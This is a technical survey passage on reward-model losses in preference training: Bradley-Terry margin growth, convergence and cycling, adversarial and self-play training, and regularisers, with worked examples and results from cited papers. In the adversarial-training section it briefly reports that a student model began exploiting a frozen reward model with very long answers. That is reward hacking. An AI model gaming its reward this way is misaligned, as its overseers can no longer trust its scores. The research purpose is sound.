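dw/dt = (α/n) Σ (yᵢ − σ(mᵢ)) · xᵢ

dyᵢ/dt = b · (σ(mᵢ) − yᵢ)

Both equations contain the same difference, so the weights at any time equal (α/(bn)) Σ (1 − yᵢ)·xᵢ. Substituting this into the first equation gives gradient flow on the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss plus (b/2α)‖w‖². In this setting, iterative data smoothing is weight decay with λ = b/α, and it has a finite optimum with non-zero margins.

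The equivalence also shows how the method accounts for the amount of evidence. Suppose each pair has its own margin, and a soft label moves at a tenth of the speed at which one comparison moves the margin. A pair with one label then settles at a margin of 1.6, a pair with 100 unanimous labels at 5.2, and a pair that A won 70 times out of 100 at 0.84. The first and last margins are rightly moderate, the first because the pair has only one label and the last because its labels are split. But the developer still chooses the speeds, and the equivalence is only a rough guide for large networks, where the labels change in a few big jumps.

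Zhu and colleagues first tested iterative data smoothing on small simulated problems with 10 or 20 responses and only 60 comparisons. Its population loss fell until it converged, while that of ordinary maximum likelihood fell and then rose. Pessimistic maximum likelihood, which subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from each reward, also overfitted, probably because a finite deduction can't correct a reward that grows without limit. They ran only one random seed, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

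The neural-network experiments used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data but replaced the human labels with ones sampled from the Bradley-Terry probabilities of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which served as the ground truth. Reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters were trained on these labels. Maximum likelihood began to overfit after one or two epochs at every size, while the test loss of iterative data smoothing kept falling until it converged. In reinforcement learning with a 125-million-parameter policy, the true reward began to fall within a few thousand steps under the maximum-likelihood reward model but kept rising under the one trained with iterative data smoothing.

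These results are encouraging, but they don't isolate the effect of the soft labels, because Zhu and colleagues restored the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss at the end of each epoch, which is a form of early stopping. The true rewards came from a Bradley-Terry model, so the experiments also didn't test preferences that no single reward can describe.

They also tried a second version, which weights each pair's loss by the model's confidence in the label. With unlimited data, the true rewards are a stationary point of this loss, but in preliminary experiments it overfitted and did worse than the first version. A theoretically correct optimum therefore does not guarantee good results on a limited dataset.

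### Comparisons between losses

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) divides losses by their behaviour at large margins. When the same response always wins a pair, the logistic loss, the exponential loss and the Savage loss, 1/(1 + e^m)², keep raising the margin. The squared loss pulls the margin back to a target, and the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), stops raising it once it reaches 1. But the hinge loss has its optimum at 1 for any majority, whether 51% or 99%, so its finite optimum doesn't reflect how many people agree.

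Tang and colleagues trained policies on a summarisation task with six such losses and judged them with an 11-billion-parameter preference model. All six losses reached a similar best performance at a similar distance from the starting model. The squared loss and its truncated version did best with a KL coefficient of about 1, and most of the others with about 10. Choosing the coefficient well mattered more than choosing the loss. This weakens the case for redesigning the loss, at least for policies, since tuning the coefficient can give much the same result with the logistic loss.

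In the most direct recent comparison of reward model losses, Xie and colleagues trained two small language models on 80,000 preference pairs, tuned the learning rate for each loss, and measured average accuracy on RewardBench.

| Loss | gemma-2b-it | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 72.25 | 75.24 |
| Bradley-Terry with label smoothing | 69.95 | 74.39 |
| Margin loss | 71.23 | 74.15 |
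| Bradley-Terry weighted by the recorded margin | 72.53 | 74.84 |
| NormBT | 73.57 | 76.96 |

Label smoothing is the only loss in the table with a finite optimum on an always-won pair, and it lowered accuracy in both models. Xie and colleagues suggest that it weakens every update, which hurts most on pairs with similar internal vectors, where the updates are already small. Their method, NormBT, gives those pairs more weight. Combining it with label smoothing raised the gemma model's score from 69.95 to 73.46, which supports their explanation. But RewardBench accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the margins, so this comparison doesn't measure the main intended benefit of label smoothing, which is better-calibrated rewards.

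In short runs the choice of loss should matter less. For margins m near zero, the Bradley-Terry loss is approximately a constant plus (m − 2)²/8, so it behaves like a squared loss with a target of 2. At a margin of 1 the approximation is off by only 0.005. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyse runs that end while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. Their guarantee, which has the same form for DPO, IPO and a hinge-loss method, is that with plentiful, well-separated data the error rate stays near zero even when the share of flipped labels approaches one half. The losses differ mainly at large margins, so redesigning the loss most affects runs long enough to reach them.

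## Whether training reaches a finite optimum when one exists

Training may not reach a finite optimum even when one exists. The clearest test is a fixed dataset on which the training loss has a minimum, either because identical comparisons have conflicting labels or because the labels are soft. Gradient training can converge to that minimum, cycle indefinitely with rewards within a bounded range, drift in directions that don't affect the loss, or diverge with margins that grow without bound.

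A linear reward model on such data can cycle if the steps are too large, but it can't diverge. Training can diverge when several layers learn together, or when the comparisons change as the policy trains.

### Step size and cycles

Suppose ten people label the same pair and nine choose A. The slope of the loss is σ(m) − 0.9, and the optimum is m = ln 9, about 2.2. Each step of gradient descent with step size η changes the margin as follows:

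m ← m − η · (σ(m) − 0.9)

Let L be the largest curvature of the loss anywhere, here 1/4, and let λ be its curvature at the optimum, here 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Standard theory guarantees convergence from any starting point if η is below 2/L, which is 8. Near the optimum, each step multiplies the remaining gap by about 1 − ηλ, so the optimum attracts nearby points only if η is below 2/λ, about 22.2. *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression with Non-Separable Data and Large Step Sizes* (Meng, Orvieto and colleagues, 2024) uses data of this kind to show how far apart the two limits can be. With one dissenting label in 100, 2/L is still 8 but 2/λ is about 202.

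| Step size η | Gap multiplier near the optimum | Path of the margin from m = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | Rises steadily to 2.2 |
| 20 | −0.8 | Jumps to 8, returns to 2.4 three steps later, then closes in from alternate sides |
| 25 | −1.25 | Ends up alternating between 1.68 and 3.11 |

At η = 25, the predicted probability of A alternates between 84% and 96% instead of settling at 90%, and the loss stays within 0.03 of its minimum. On two real datasets, Meng and colleagues found that cycles of two steps appear once η passes 2/λ. As η rises further, the cycle length doubles repeatedly until the path becomes chaotic.

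None of this is divergence. In the example, a step from above 2.2 lowers the margin by at most 0.1η, and a step from below raises it by at most 0.9η. The margin therefore can't leave the range from 2.2 − 0.1η to 2.2 + 0.9η once it is inside. Something similar holds for any linear reward model with a unique finite optimum. A pair's loss is always greater than minus its margin, so when the data overlap, the average loss is at least c‖w‖ for some positive c. Because the loss is convex, one step from w to w′ then satisfies

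‖w′‖² ≤ ‖w‖² − 2η(c‖w‖ − ln 2) + η²G²

where G is the length of the longest feature difference. Once ‖w‖ is large enough, the right-hand side is smaller than ‖w‖² and the weights shrink, whatever the fixed step size.

Meng and colleagues prove that keeping the step size η below 2/λ does not guarantee that gradient descent converges from every starting point. With a single weight, gradient descent converges from any starting point if η is at most 1/λ, but for every η between 1/λ and 2/λ there is a dataset on which it can settle into a cycle. With two or more weights, such a dataset exists even if η is an arbitrarily small fraction of 2/λ.

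In one of their examples, 250 pairs have a feature difference of 1, 200 have a difference of −1, and 15 have a difference of 70. The optimal weight is about 0.22, and the step size is 1.5/λ, or about 6.3, where λ is the loss's curvature at the optimum. While the weight is clearly positive, the 15 large pairs contribute almost no gradient. If a step takes the weight slightly below zero, the model ranks all 15 incorrectly, and their gradient raises the weight to about 14.5. Six steps later, the weight is just below zero again, and the cycle repeats. A run that starts close enough to 0.22 converges with the same step size. This step size is about 125 times the safe limit of 2/L, where L is the loss's maximum curvature, because the large pairs raise L to about 40.

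Such outliers are unusual. On the two real datasets, whose features lie between −1 and 1, Meng and colleagues tried 1,024 starting points for each step size and saw no clear cycle below 2/λ. *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression* (Meng, Goujaud and colleagues, 2025) examines whether feature differences of equal length rule out these cycles. They do when the model has one weight, which covers the ten labels above, and the lengths may differ by a factor of up to four. Cycles are still possible with two weights. In a counterexample with 809 examples, 800 of them identical, gradient descent can alternate between two points at a step size of about 94% of 2/λ. If the features are spread evenly over a sphere, gradient descent on the population loss converges for every step size below 2/λ.

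Neither result applies directly to a reward model's final layer, because normalisation gives the internal vectors similar lengths but the difference between two of them can still be tiny or large. Still, cycles at step sizes below 2/λ seem to need both very large steps and unusual data. On separable data, any constant step size leads to the same unlimited growth, because there is no finite optimum to overshoot.

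Small batches also keep the margin from settling exactly at its optimum. In the ten-label example, a step on a label for A at the optimum still raises the margin slightly, and a step on the one label for B lowers it nine times as much. If every step uses one label drawn at random, the margin fluctuates around 2.2 with a standard deviation of roughly √(η/2), which is 0.07 at a step size of η = 0.01. Lowering the step size during the run shrinks the fluctuations.

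Training can also stop before it reaches the optimum. Under gradient flow, the time scale for approaching the optimum is about 5 units for pairs with a 70% majority, 11 for 90% and 101 for 99%. The most lopsided pairs have the largest optimal margins and take the longest to reach them.

When several layers learn, large steps can cause true divergence. Suppose the margin is the product of two weights, m = ab, and both start at 1. On the same ten labels with η = 25, the margin goes from 1 to 27, 61 and 138, and keeps growing by a factor of 2.25 per step. Each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, so the steps grow along with the weights. With η = 1 the margin converges to ln 9 as before. A network can therefore diverge at a badly chosen learning rate even when a finite optimum exists, but this is easy to recognise because the training loss grows rapidly instead of falling.

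### What the optimum leaves undetermined

Convergence fixes the margins that affect the loss but does not determine the overall level of rewards on each prompt. If each response's reward is a separate parameter, gradient descent never changes this level, because each step raises the preferred response's reward by as much as it lowers the rejected one's. In a network, features shared between responses can change the level. For example, if the weight for citing a source rises from 0 to 0.85, both rewards rise by 0.85 on any prompt where both responses cite a source, and their margin stays the same.

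With a separate reward model this drift is mostly harmless. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, scores each response relative to others for the same prompt, which removes the level altogether. It matters much more in methods such as DPO, where a response's reward is the log of the ratio between its new and old probabilities. Suppose the starting policy gives the preferred and the rejected response a probability of 0.2 each, and a third response 0.6. The two trained policies below have the same margin, ln 10, and so the same loss:

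| Policy | Preferred | Rejected | Third response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Preferred response gains | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.56 |
| Both responses lose | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.89 |

In the last row, training has halved the probability of the preferred response, and most of the probability has gone to a response that nobody judged.

The loss also doesn't determine the rewards of responses outside the comparisons, which depend on how the network generalises. Suppose the two responses in every training pair differ by 1 in one feature and by 0.1 in another, and the response with more of both wins 70% of the time. A linear reward model with weights w₁ and w₂ minimises the loss whenever w₁ + 0.1·w₂ = 0.85. Starting from zero, gradient descent ends at w₂ = 0.08. An idealised Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient moves both weights equally and ends near w₂ = 0.77. For two new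 responses that differ by 1 in the second feature alone, the model predicts a 52% preference after gradient descent and a 68% preference after Adam. Both runs have converged to practically the same training loss.

Gradient descent never changes the part of the weights along the line of equally good solutions, so a random initial preference in that direction lasts the whole run unless weight decay slowly removes it. This leftover preference is probably a bigger practical problem than cycling, because a policy trained to maximise reward is likely to produce responses unlike those in the data, where it can affect the reward.

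### When the comparisons change as the policy trains

The analysis so far assumes fixed data, but many developers collect new comparisons from the current policy, so the mix of responses shifts during training. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, this shift doesn't move the optimum, because the true rewards r* give every pair its best margin however often the pair appears. Similarly, for policies, Calandriello and colleagues prove that under the Bradley-Terry model the usual RLHF solution is a stationary point of DPO on the policy's own responses, as it is on a fixed dataset.

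Reaching the optimum also requires full coverage, where the comparisons keep linking all the responses. As the policy samples a response less often, the average gradient on its reward shrinks. If the response's share of the comparisons falls from 10% to 0.1%, correcting an error in its reward takes about 100 times as long. If the share falls to zero, its reward becomes another free direction, which the loss doesn't constrain.

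If the model is misspecified, the optimum moves. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each with probability 0.7. The first two preferences would require A to beat C with probability 0.84 under the Bradley-Terry model, so no set of rewards fits all three. The best compromise depends on which comparisons are common:

| Most common comparisons | Margin of A over B | Margin of B over C | Margin of A over C |
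|---|---|---|---|
| All three equally | 0.58 | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| A with B, and B with C | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.69 |
| A with C | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.85 |

The margin of A over C doubles between the last row and the middle one, although nobody's preferences have changed.

When preferences are circular, even the ranking can keep changing. Suppose A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. If the policy mostly produces A, most comparisons involve A, and C gets the highest reward because it beats A. When the policy moves to C, B gets the highest reward, and when it moves to B, A does again. The rewards stay finite, but they and the policy may never converge.

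Calandriello and colleagues show what a resting point looks like for IPO on the policy's own responses. The policy π must satisfy

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp( (win rate of y against π) / τ )

where π appears on both sides. Such a policy is a Nash equilibrium, one that no other policy can improve on when it plays against it under the same KL penalty. If π₀ is uniform and the three circular preferences are equally strong, the equilibrium is the uniform policy, under which every response wins half the time. DPO on the policy's own responses generally rests elsewhere. With only two responses, the two methods agree only if people are split evenly. The equation describes where training could stop, and says nothing about whether a given run gets there.

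### Demonstrations against the policy's own responses

Some methods replace labelers with demonstrations, which are example answers from people or a stronger model, and treat each demonstration as preferred to an answer from the current policy. Although the demonstration wins every comparison, a finite optimum may still exist, because the same response can be the demonstration in one pair and the policy's answer in another.

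For a given prompt, let p(y) be the probability of response y among the demonstrations and q(y) its probability under the policy. A pair in which A is the demonstration and B comes from the policy has probability p(A)q(B), and the reverse has probability p(B)q(A). The loss on such pairs is therefore lowest when the margin equals the log of the odds that A is the demonstration:

r(A) − r(B) = log( p(A)q(B) / (p(B)q(A)) ) = log( p(A)/q(A) ) − log( p(B)/q(B) )

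Setting r(y) = log(p(y)/q(y)) + c satisfies this for all pairs at once, where the constant c can differ between prompts. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a finite set of responses that all have positive probability under both p and q. A response that appears only in the demonstrations never loses, so its optimal reward is infinite, while a response that only the policy produces has an optimal reward of minus infinity.

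Suppose there are two responses and the demonstrations contain each half the time, so p(A) = 0.5. As the policy moves away from A, the optimum moves too:

| Policy's probability of A | Share of A–B pairs in which A is the demonstration | Optimal reward of A, with c = 0 | Optimal margin of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 75% | 0.69 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 1.61 | 2.20 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 3.91 | 4.60 |

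Every row has a finite optimum, but the optimum grows without limit as the policy's probability of A goes to zero. A high reward for A also encourages the policy to produce A more often, which counteracts this growth. If the policy comes to match the demonstrations, all the margins go to zero.

For long texts, the optimal margin can be finite but too large to reach in practice. Averaged over the pairs, it equals the KL divergence of p from q plus that of q from p. If each divergence is only 0.1 nats per token, the average optimal margin for 300-token answers is 60. Plain gradient flow on a single pair would need a time of about e⁶⁰ to reach a margin of that size. Also, hardly any text in a finite dataset of long answers appears as both a preferred and a rejected answer, so the training data are usually separable even though the population loss has a finite optimum.

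### Adversarial training of the reward model

Retraining the reward model against each new version of the policy makes training a game between the two models, as in generative adversarial networks (GANs). Even if both models take small steps, they can fail to reach the equilibrium. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) gives a simple example in which GAN training without regularisation does not converge.

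A reward-model version of the problem needs just two numbers. The demonstration is the number 0, the policy's answer is θ, and the reward of an answer y is ψy. The Bradley-Terry loss is log(1 + e^(ψθ)), which the reward model lowers and the policy raises:

ψ ← ψ − ηθ·σ(ψθ)

θ ← θ + ηψ·σ(ψθ)

The equilibrium is at ψ = θ = 0. If both players move at the same time, each step multiplies the squared distance from it, ψ² + θ², by 1 + η²σ(ψθ)². With extremely small steps the pair circles the equilibrium at a nearly constant distance, but with ordinary steps it spirals outwards. At η = 0.1 the distance doubles in roughly 550 steps. This divergence, even with small steps, comes from the interaction between the players, because each player's problem is simple on its own.

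Mescheder and colleagues prove that penalising the slope of the discriminator, which corresponds to the reward model, restores convergence near the equilibrium. In the two-number game, this means adding a multiple of ψ² to the reward model's loss. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) extends the proof to a GAN loss that, like the Bradley-Terry loss, depends on the difference between two scores. Both results apply only when training starts close to the equilibrium, and neither covers language models trained by reinforcement learning.

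Experiments with language models are more encouraging than the two-number game. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025), Ye, Dong and colleagues trained small open models to imitate OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, using only its text outputs. They used the Bradley-Terry loss to train a reward model to prefer the teacher's answers to the student's, and kept updating it as the student improved. Training stayed stable for thousands of steps. When they instead trained the reward model first and then froze it, the student began to exploit it after about 300 steps and wrote answers of up to 1,300 tokens. A moving optimum helped here because the reward model could lower the reward for an exploit once the student started to use it.

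Ye and colleagues first trained both the student and the reward model on the teacher's answers for one epoch. When they skipped this warm-up for the student, the 7-billion-parameter student's score on the main test set fell from 50.8 to 49.7. They attribute the drop to the reward model distinguishing the student's answers from the teacher's too easily. The density ratio predicts this when p and q are far apart. When they skipped the warm-up for the reward model, the score was 49.0, slightly worse than plain imitation at 49.2.

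Ma and colleagues found that this method's reward model ranked the teacher's answer above a fresh answer from the student 89% of the time on average over 748 updates. Teacher and student therefore remained easy to distinguish, and training was still far from an equilibrium, where the figure would be 50%. On six occasions the figure fell below 50%, meaning the reward model was briefly worse than guessing after a change in the student.

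Their remedy is to draw half of each batch from a pool of the 4,096 most recent comparisons. In the two-response example, suppose the policy's probability of A has dropped to 0.01 but the pool dates from when it was 0.5. The mixture then contains A with probability 0.255, and the optimal margin is 1.07 instead of 4.60. In the experiment, accuracy varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.068 instead of 0.087, and fell below 50% only once. The trained students' average scores rose by 1 to 2 percentage points. The accuracy figures come from one run per method, and since each student produced its own answers, we can't tell whether the reward model or the student became steadier.

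### Self-play

Self-play removes the separate reward model. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) introduces SPIN, which applies a DPO-style loss to pairs of a human-written answer and an answer from the previous version of the policy, πₜ. A response's reward is β times the log of the ratio between its new and old probabilities. Setting this equal to the density ratio, up to a constant, gives the next policy:

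πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y) · ( p(y)/πₜ(y) )^(1/β)

If the policy already matches the human answers, it doesn't change. Otherwise the outcome depends on β. Each iteration multiplies the remaining gap, log(p/πₜ), by 1 − 1/β, up to an additive constant. With β = 2 the gap halves each time, and with β = 1 it disappears after one iteration. With β = 0.5 the policy overshoots by the size of the previous gap, so a probability of 0.25 that should be 0.5 becomes 0.75, then 0.25 again. When β is below 0.5, the gap grows. At β = 0.1 the multiplier is −9, and the same policy would jump from 0.25 to 0.99995 and then to almost zero.

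The sequence of optima can diverge even when every iteration has a finite optimum. Real runs overshoot less because they stop each iteration after a few epochs, well short of the minimum. The SPIN paper recommends a larger β as the policy gets closer to the human answers. To prevent excessive rewards, it also chooses the logistic loss over a linear loss, which has no lower bound, but on separable pairs the logistic loss only slows reward growth.

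The paper reports average benchmark gains of 2.66 points in the first iteration and 1.32 in the second, with later gains approaching zero. Other groups found the method less stable than this apparent convergence suggests. Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* that SPIN's official code departs from the published algorithm by drawing the rejected answers equally from the two previous policies. They confirmed in experiments with a 2-billion-parameter model that this mixture is needed. Averaging over all earlier policies also gave promising results from the third iteration on. Like the pool of old comparisons, both changes stop the rejected answers from shifting completely at every update.

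In *SPACE*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran SPIN for five iterations on Mistral-7B. They compared it with their own method on ten benchmarks, where the starting model averaged 48.42.

| Method | Iteration 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 48.51 | 47.82 | 49.33 | 48.61 | 48.57 |
| Self-play with the IPO loss | 48.54 | 48.13 | 48.24 | 48.45 | 48.42 |
| SPACE | 50.18 | 51.48 | 51.83 | 52.03 | 52.43 |

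SPIN's scores move up and down within a narrow range rather than diverging, and five iterations are too few to tell a cycle from noise. The IPO loss has a finite optimum on every pair, yet training with it hardly improved on the starting model.

Wang and colleagues blame the loss, which becomes constant if every generated answer is identical to the human answer it is paired with. This explanation is too strong, because two sources can have the same distribution and still produce different answers in most pairs, and the loss then has a clear minimum. For example, with two equally likely answers, half of the pairs contain one of each, and the loss has a curvature of 1/8 at a margin of zero.

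Their measurements suggest that drift in the level of the rewards is a better explanation. During SPIN's first iteration, the rewards of both human and generated answers fell, and the margins grew because those of the generated answers fell faster. Since these rewards are log-ratios of probabilities, the model was becoming less likely to write the human answers. SPACE prevents this by classifying each answer separately as human or generated. Its optimal reward is log(p/q) with no free constant, and the rewards of the human answers rose during training. However, the comparison with SPIN doesn't isolate this change, because SPACE also has no β. This is equivalent to setting β = 1, the value at which exact minimisation doesn't overshoot.

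Fixing the level did not help in the adversarial setting. When Ye and colleagues replaced the Bradley-Terry loss with a cross-entropy loss, the score of their 3-billion-parameter student fell from 48.9 to 47.9. Their reward model was a separate network and they trained the student with GRPO, so the level did not affect the student.

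## Whether large reward models show the growth, and what it costs

Only a few experiments have tested whether margins grow in reward models built on language models. They show clear signs of growth inside the networks. The evidence that growth itself does harm is much weaker, partly because the studies rarely report the margins.

### Growth in the internal vectors

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed measurements, in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*. They trained reward models from Llama-3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. Each of the 51,200 training prompts had two responses, drawn from a pool that 17 language models had written. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judgement to label the better response. Each of the four test sets paired either the training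 prompts or new ones with new responses, from either the same 17 models or four others.

For a reward model with a linear head η on top of an internal vector φ, the margin is a product of three factors:

margin = ‖η‖ · ‖φ_preferred − φ_rejected‖ · cos ψ

where ψ is the angle between the head and the difference of the two vectors. If margins grow, at least one factor must grow. The head starts with a length of about 1, and across four random seeds per model it was still near 1 after training. The distance between the two internal vectors rose from epoch to epoch in both of the 3-billion-parameter models that Hong and colleagues plotted. It also spread out, with a long tail of pairs that ended up very far apart.

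Hong and colleagues argue that the head's length stays steady because its gradient, the prediction error times the distance, remains small. The distance is small early in training, and the error is small later. The low learning rate is a simpler explanation. With batches of 128 pairs, an epoch takes 400 steps. For the 3-billion-parameter models, the learning rate peaked at 3 × 10⁻⁶, then decayed linearly, so under Adam each weight could move by only about 0.0006 per epoch. Even if all 3,072 weights in Llama-3.2-3B's head moved that far, its length would change by only about 3%. The layers below have billions of weights, so their small movements add up.

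The steady head doesn't contradict the earlier proof that the head must eventually grow, because that proof applies only once the average training loss falls below ln 2 / 51,200, or about 0.000014.

The third factor, the cosine between the head and the difference vector, may matter most, and Hong and colleagues don't report it. A randomly initialised head with 3,072 weights is almost perpendicular to any given difference vector, with a typical cosine of about 0.018. Raising the cosine to 0.5 would multiply the margin by 28 without any change in distance. So the growing distance is good evidence that training pulls the responses apart, but we can't determine from it how large the margins became.

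The labels also limit what this experiment can show about finite optima. ArmoRM always labels the response it scores higher as preferred, so every true preference probability is 0 or 1, and even the population loss has no finite optimum. Ever larger margins are correct for such labels, but with human labels the same growth would make the model overconfident on pairs that annotators disagree on.

### A penalty that fixes the level

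Hong and colleagues think the main cause of poor generalisation is the spread in the lengths of the internal vectors. To reduce it, they propose batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, which penalises the square of the average reward in a batch of B pairs:

L + λ · ( (1/2B) Σ (r_preferred + r_rejected) )²

Suppose every preferred response gets a reward of +M and every rejected one gets −M. The average reward is zero for any M, so the penalty is zero too, while the Bradley-Terry loss log(1 + e^(−2M)) keeps falling as M grows. The penalty fixes the overall level of the rewards but doesn't bound the margins between preferred and rejected responses, so there is still no finite optimum on labels that the network can fit this way.

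Differentiating the penalty gives every response the same gradient, proportional to the batch average reward. The paper's derivation instead gives each response a gradient proportional to its own reward, which would pull extreme rewards back towards zero. That gradient belongs to a different penalty, the average squared reward, which, unlike the stated penalty, limits margins. At λ = 0.001, it would put the best margin for an always-won pair at 5.8. Anyone reproducing the results should check which of the two penalties the released code computes.

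Hong and colleagues compared their method with four other losses. The table gives results on the hardest test set, which has new prompts and new response models. The measure is Kendall's τ, the share of pairs the model ranks correctly minus the share it ranks wrongly.

| Loss | Margin on an always-won pair | Llama 1B | Qwen 1.5B | Llama 3B | Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | Grows without limit | 0.507 | 0.557 | 0.609 | 0.587 |
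| Bradley-Terry with sum-to-zero penalty | Grows without limit | 0.521 | 0.557 | 0.631 | 0.611 |
| Hinge | Stops at a target | 0.513 | 0.556 | 0.610 | 0.569 |
| Normalised margin | Loss ignores the scale | 0.449 | 0.451 | 0.551 | 0.528 |
| Bradley-Terry with extra push | Grows without limit | 0.494 | 0.520 | 0.585 | 0.556 |

The penalty helped three of the four models. With the largest gain, from 0.587 to 0.611, the model ranked about 1.2% more of the pairs correctly. The penalty made almost no difference on the in-domain test set.

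The two losses that don't reward unlimited margin growth did not do best, although they should have if growing margins were the main problem. The hinge loss was about level with Bradley-Terry on three models and worse on the fourth. The normalised loss, which divides the margin by √(r_preferred² + r_rejected²), was the worst in every column. The last loss also pushes each preferred reward to be positive and each rejected reward to be negative, and it did worse than plain Bradley-Terry everywhere. Hong and colleagues take this as support for their hypothesis, but that loss also constrains each reward's level, which Bradley-Terry leaves free, so it changes two things at once. The hinge comparison isn't decisive either, because the hinge has little effect if few margins reach its target during training.

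### What could explain the gain

Hong and colleagues then applied the penalty to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and tested it on RM-Bench. The response with the more elaborate style is the worse one in this benchmark's hard comparisons and the better one in its easy comparisons.

| λ | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| 0.0001 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
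| 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

The main improvement the paper reports, more than 5% on complex preference prediction, is on hard comparisons like these. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because accuracy on easy comparisons fell about as much as accuracy on hard ones rose. The first row is a checkpoint that another group, Skywork, released, so it may differ from the others in more than the penalty. The last three rows are a fairer comparison, and they also show a gain on hard comparisons and a loss on easy ones.

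A smaller weight on length and style would produce this pattern, and a penalty on the reward level can indirectly reduce that weight. Suppose a model has a single weight w on length, and each pair consists of a response of length 2 and one of length 1, with the longer one always preferred. The margin is then w and the average reward is 1.5w, so the penalty is 2.25λw², which also penalises the margin. At λ = 0.001, the best margin is 4.0 instead of infinity. The effect disappears once the network learns to subtract 1.5w from every reward, but a short run may end before that happens. This is only a hypothesis, since Hong and colleagues didn't measure how much weight their models put on length.

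The penalty also discourages differences in average reward between prompts. If a pair's average reward has mean μ and variance V across prompts, the expected penalty on a random batch of B pairs is λ(μ² + V/B). The V/B term is small when B = 128, but even a weak penalty can shift these averages because the Bradley-Terry loss does not directly constrain them.

The policy experiments fit the idea that the penalty changed which features the model rewards. Hong and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with RLOO, which compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt. They used two responses per prompt, so the overall reward level cancelled out and any benefit had to come from the difference between the two rewards. The policy's ArmoRM score stopped improving halfway through training when the 3-billion-parameter reward model used plain Bradley-Terry,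 but kept rising when it included the penalty.

With the 8-billion-parameter reward models, answers on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark averaged 1,337 characters with the penalty, 2,180 without it, and 2,247 before reinforcement learning. The paper reports this as a 40% reduction in length. The reported 7% gain in win rate is relative, from 8.41% to 9.02%. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 9% has a standard error of up to about one percentage point, and the gain could easily be noise. The difference in length is too large to be noise, but it again depends on the comparison with Skywork's checkpoint.

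### Uneven growth across pairs

The distance between internal vectors also determines which margins grow fastest. In Xie and colleagues' formula, given earlier, a pair's gradient is its prediction error times a factor that depends on this distance. They tested the formula by grouping pairs with nearly equal prediction errors. Within each group, pairs that were further apart still had larger gradients.

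The distance affects how fast the margin grows through both the size of the update and how far that update moves the margin. Suppose only the final layer learns, and two pairs have distances of 1 and 10 and don't affect each other. Under gradient flow, the second pair's margin initially grows 100 times as fast as the first's.

NormBT, the method that Xie and colleagues presented at the ICML 2026 conference, corrects for the distance. It multiplies each pair's loss by μ/‖φ_preferred − φ_rejected‖, where μ is a running average of the distance over recent batches. This removes one of the two factors. The table shows both margins, with μ fixed at 5.5:

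| Time t | Bradley-Terry, distance 1 | Bradley-Terry, distance 10 | NormBT, distance 1 | NormBT, distance 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 4.6 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 9.2 | 6.3 | 8.6 |

The gap between the margins shrinks by about half. Both margins still grow without limit, because multiplying a pair's loss by a positive number doesn't give that loss a minimum at a finite margin.

Across two base models and two datasets of 80,000 pairs, NormBT raised average accuracy on RewardBench by 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points. On the reasoning pairs, which tend to be close together, the gains ranged from 3.25 to 7.55 points. In a repeat with half the data and five random seeds, the reported gains were 1.46 ± 0.61 points on average and 5.16 ± 2.13 points on reasoning. When the two methods disagreed about a pair, NormBT's advantage was clearest for pairs that were close together. It also chose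 better answers from sets of up to 402 candidates, as judged by a larger reward model.

Without the running average, the gemma model's average accuracy fell to 67.78%, below the 72.25% of plain Bradley-Terry. Xie and colleagues attribute the drop to drift in the distances, whose average shifted substantially during training on both datasets. Part of the drop may also come from a lower effective learning rate, because they trained with stochastic gradient descent, where dividing every loss by a large distance makes the steps smaller. Adam would cancel most of that change in overall scale, but not the difference in weight between pairs in the same batch.

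These results suggest that uneven margin growth is harmful. Pairs that differ in one decisive detail get too little training while the margins on obvious pairs keep rising. Large margins do not seem harmful in themselves, though, because NormBT improves the ranking by making some margins grow faster.

### Memorised pairs

Researchers can test whether reward models memorise individual labels by comparing models that trained on a pair with models that didn't. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) did this in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, using LoRA to train a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 25 overlapping subsets of each of two datasets, PRISM (57,900 pairs) and Community (137,000 pairs). Each pair was in the training data 20 times and held out five times. They measured memorisation as the difference between the average predicted probability of the human label when the pair was in the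 training data and when it was held out.

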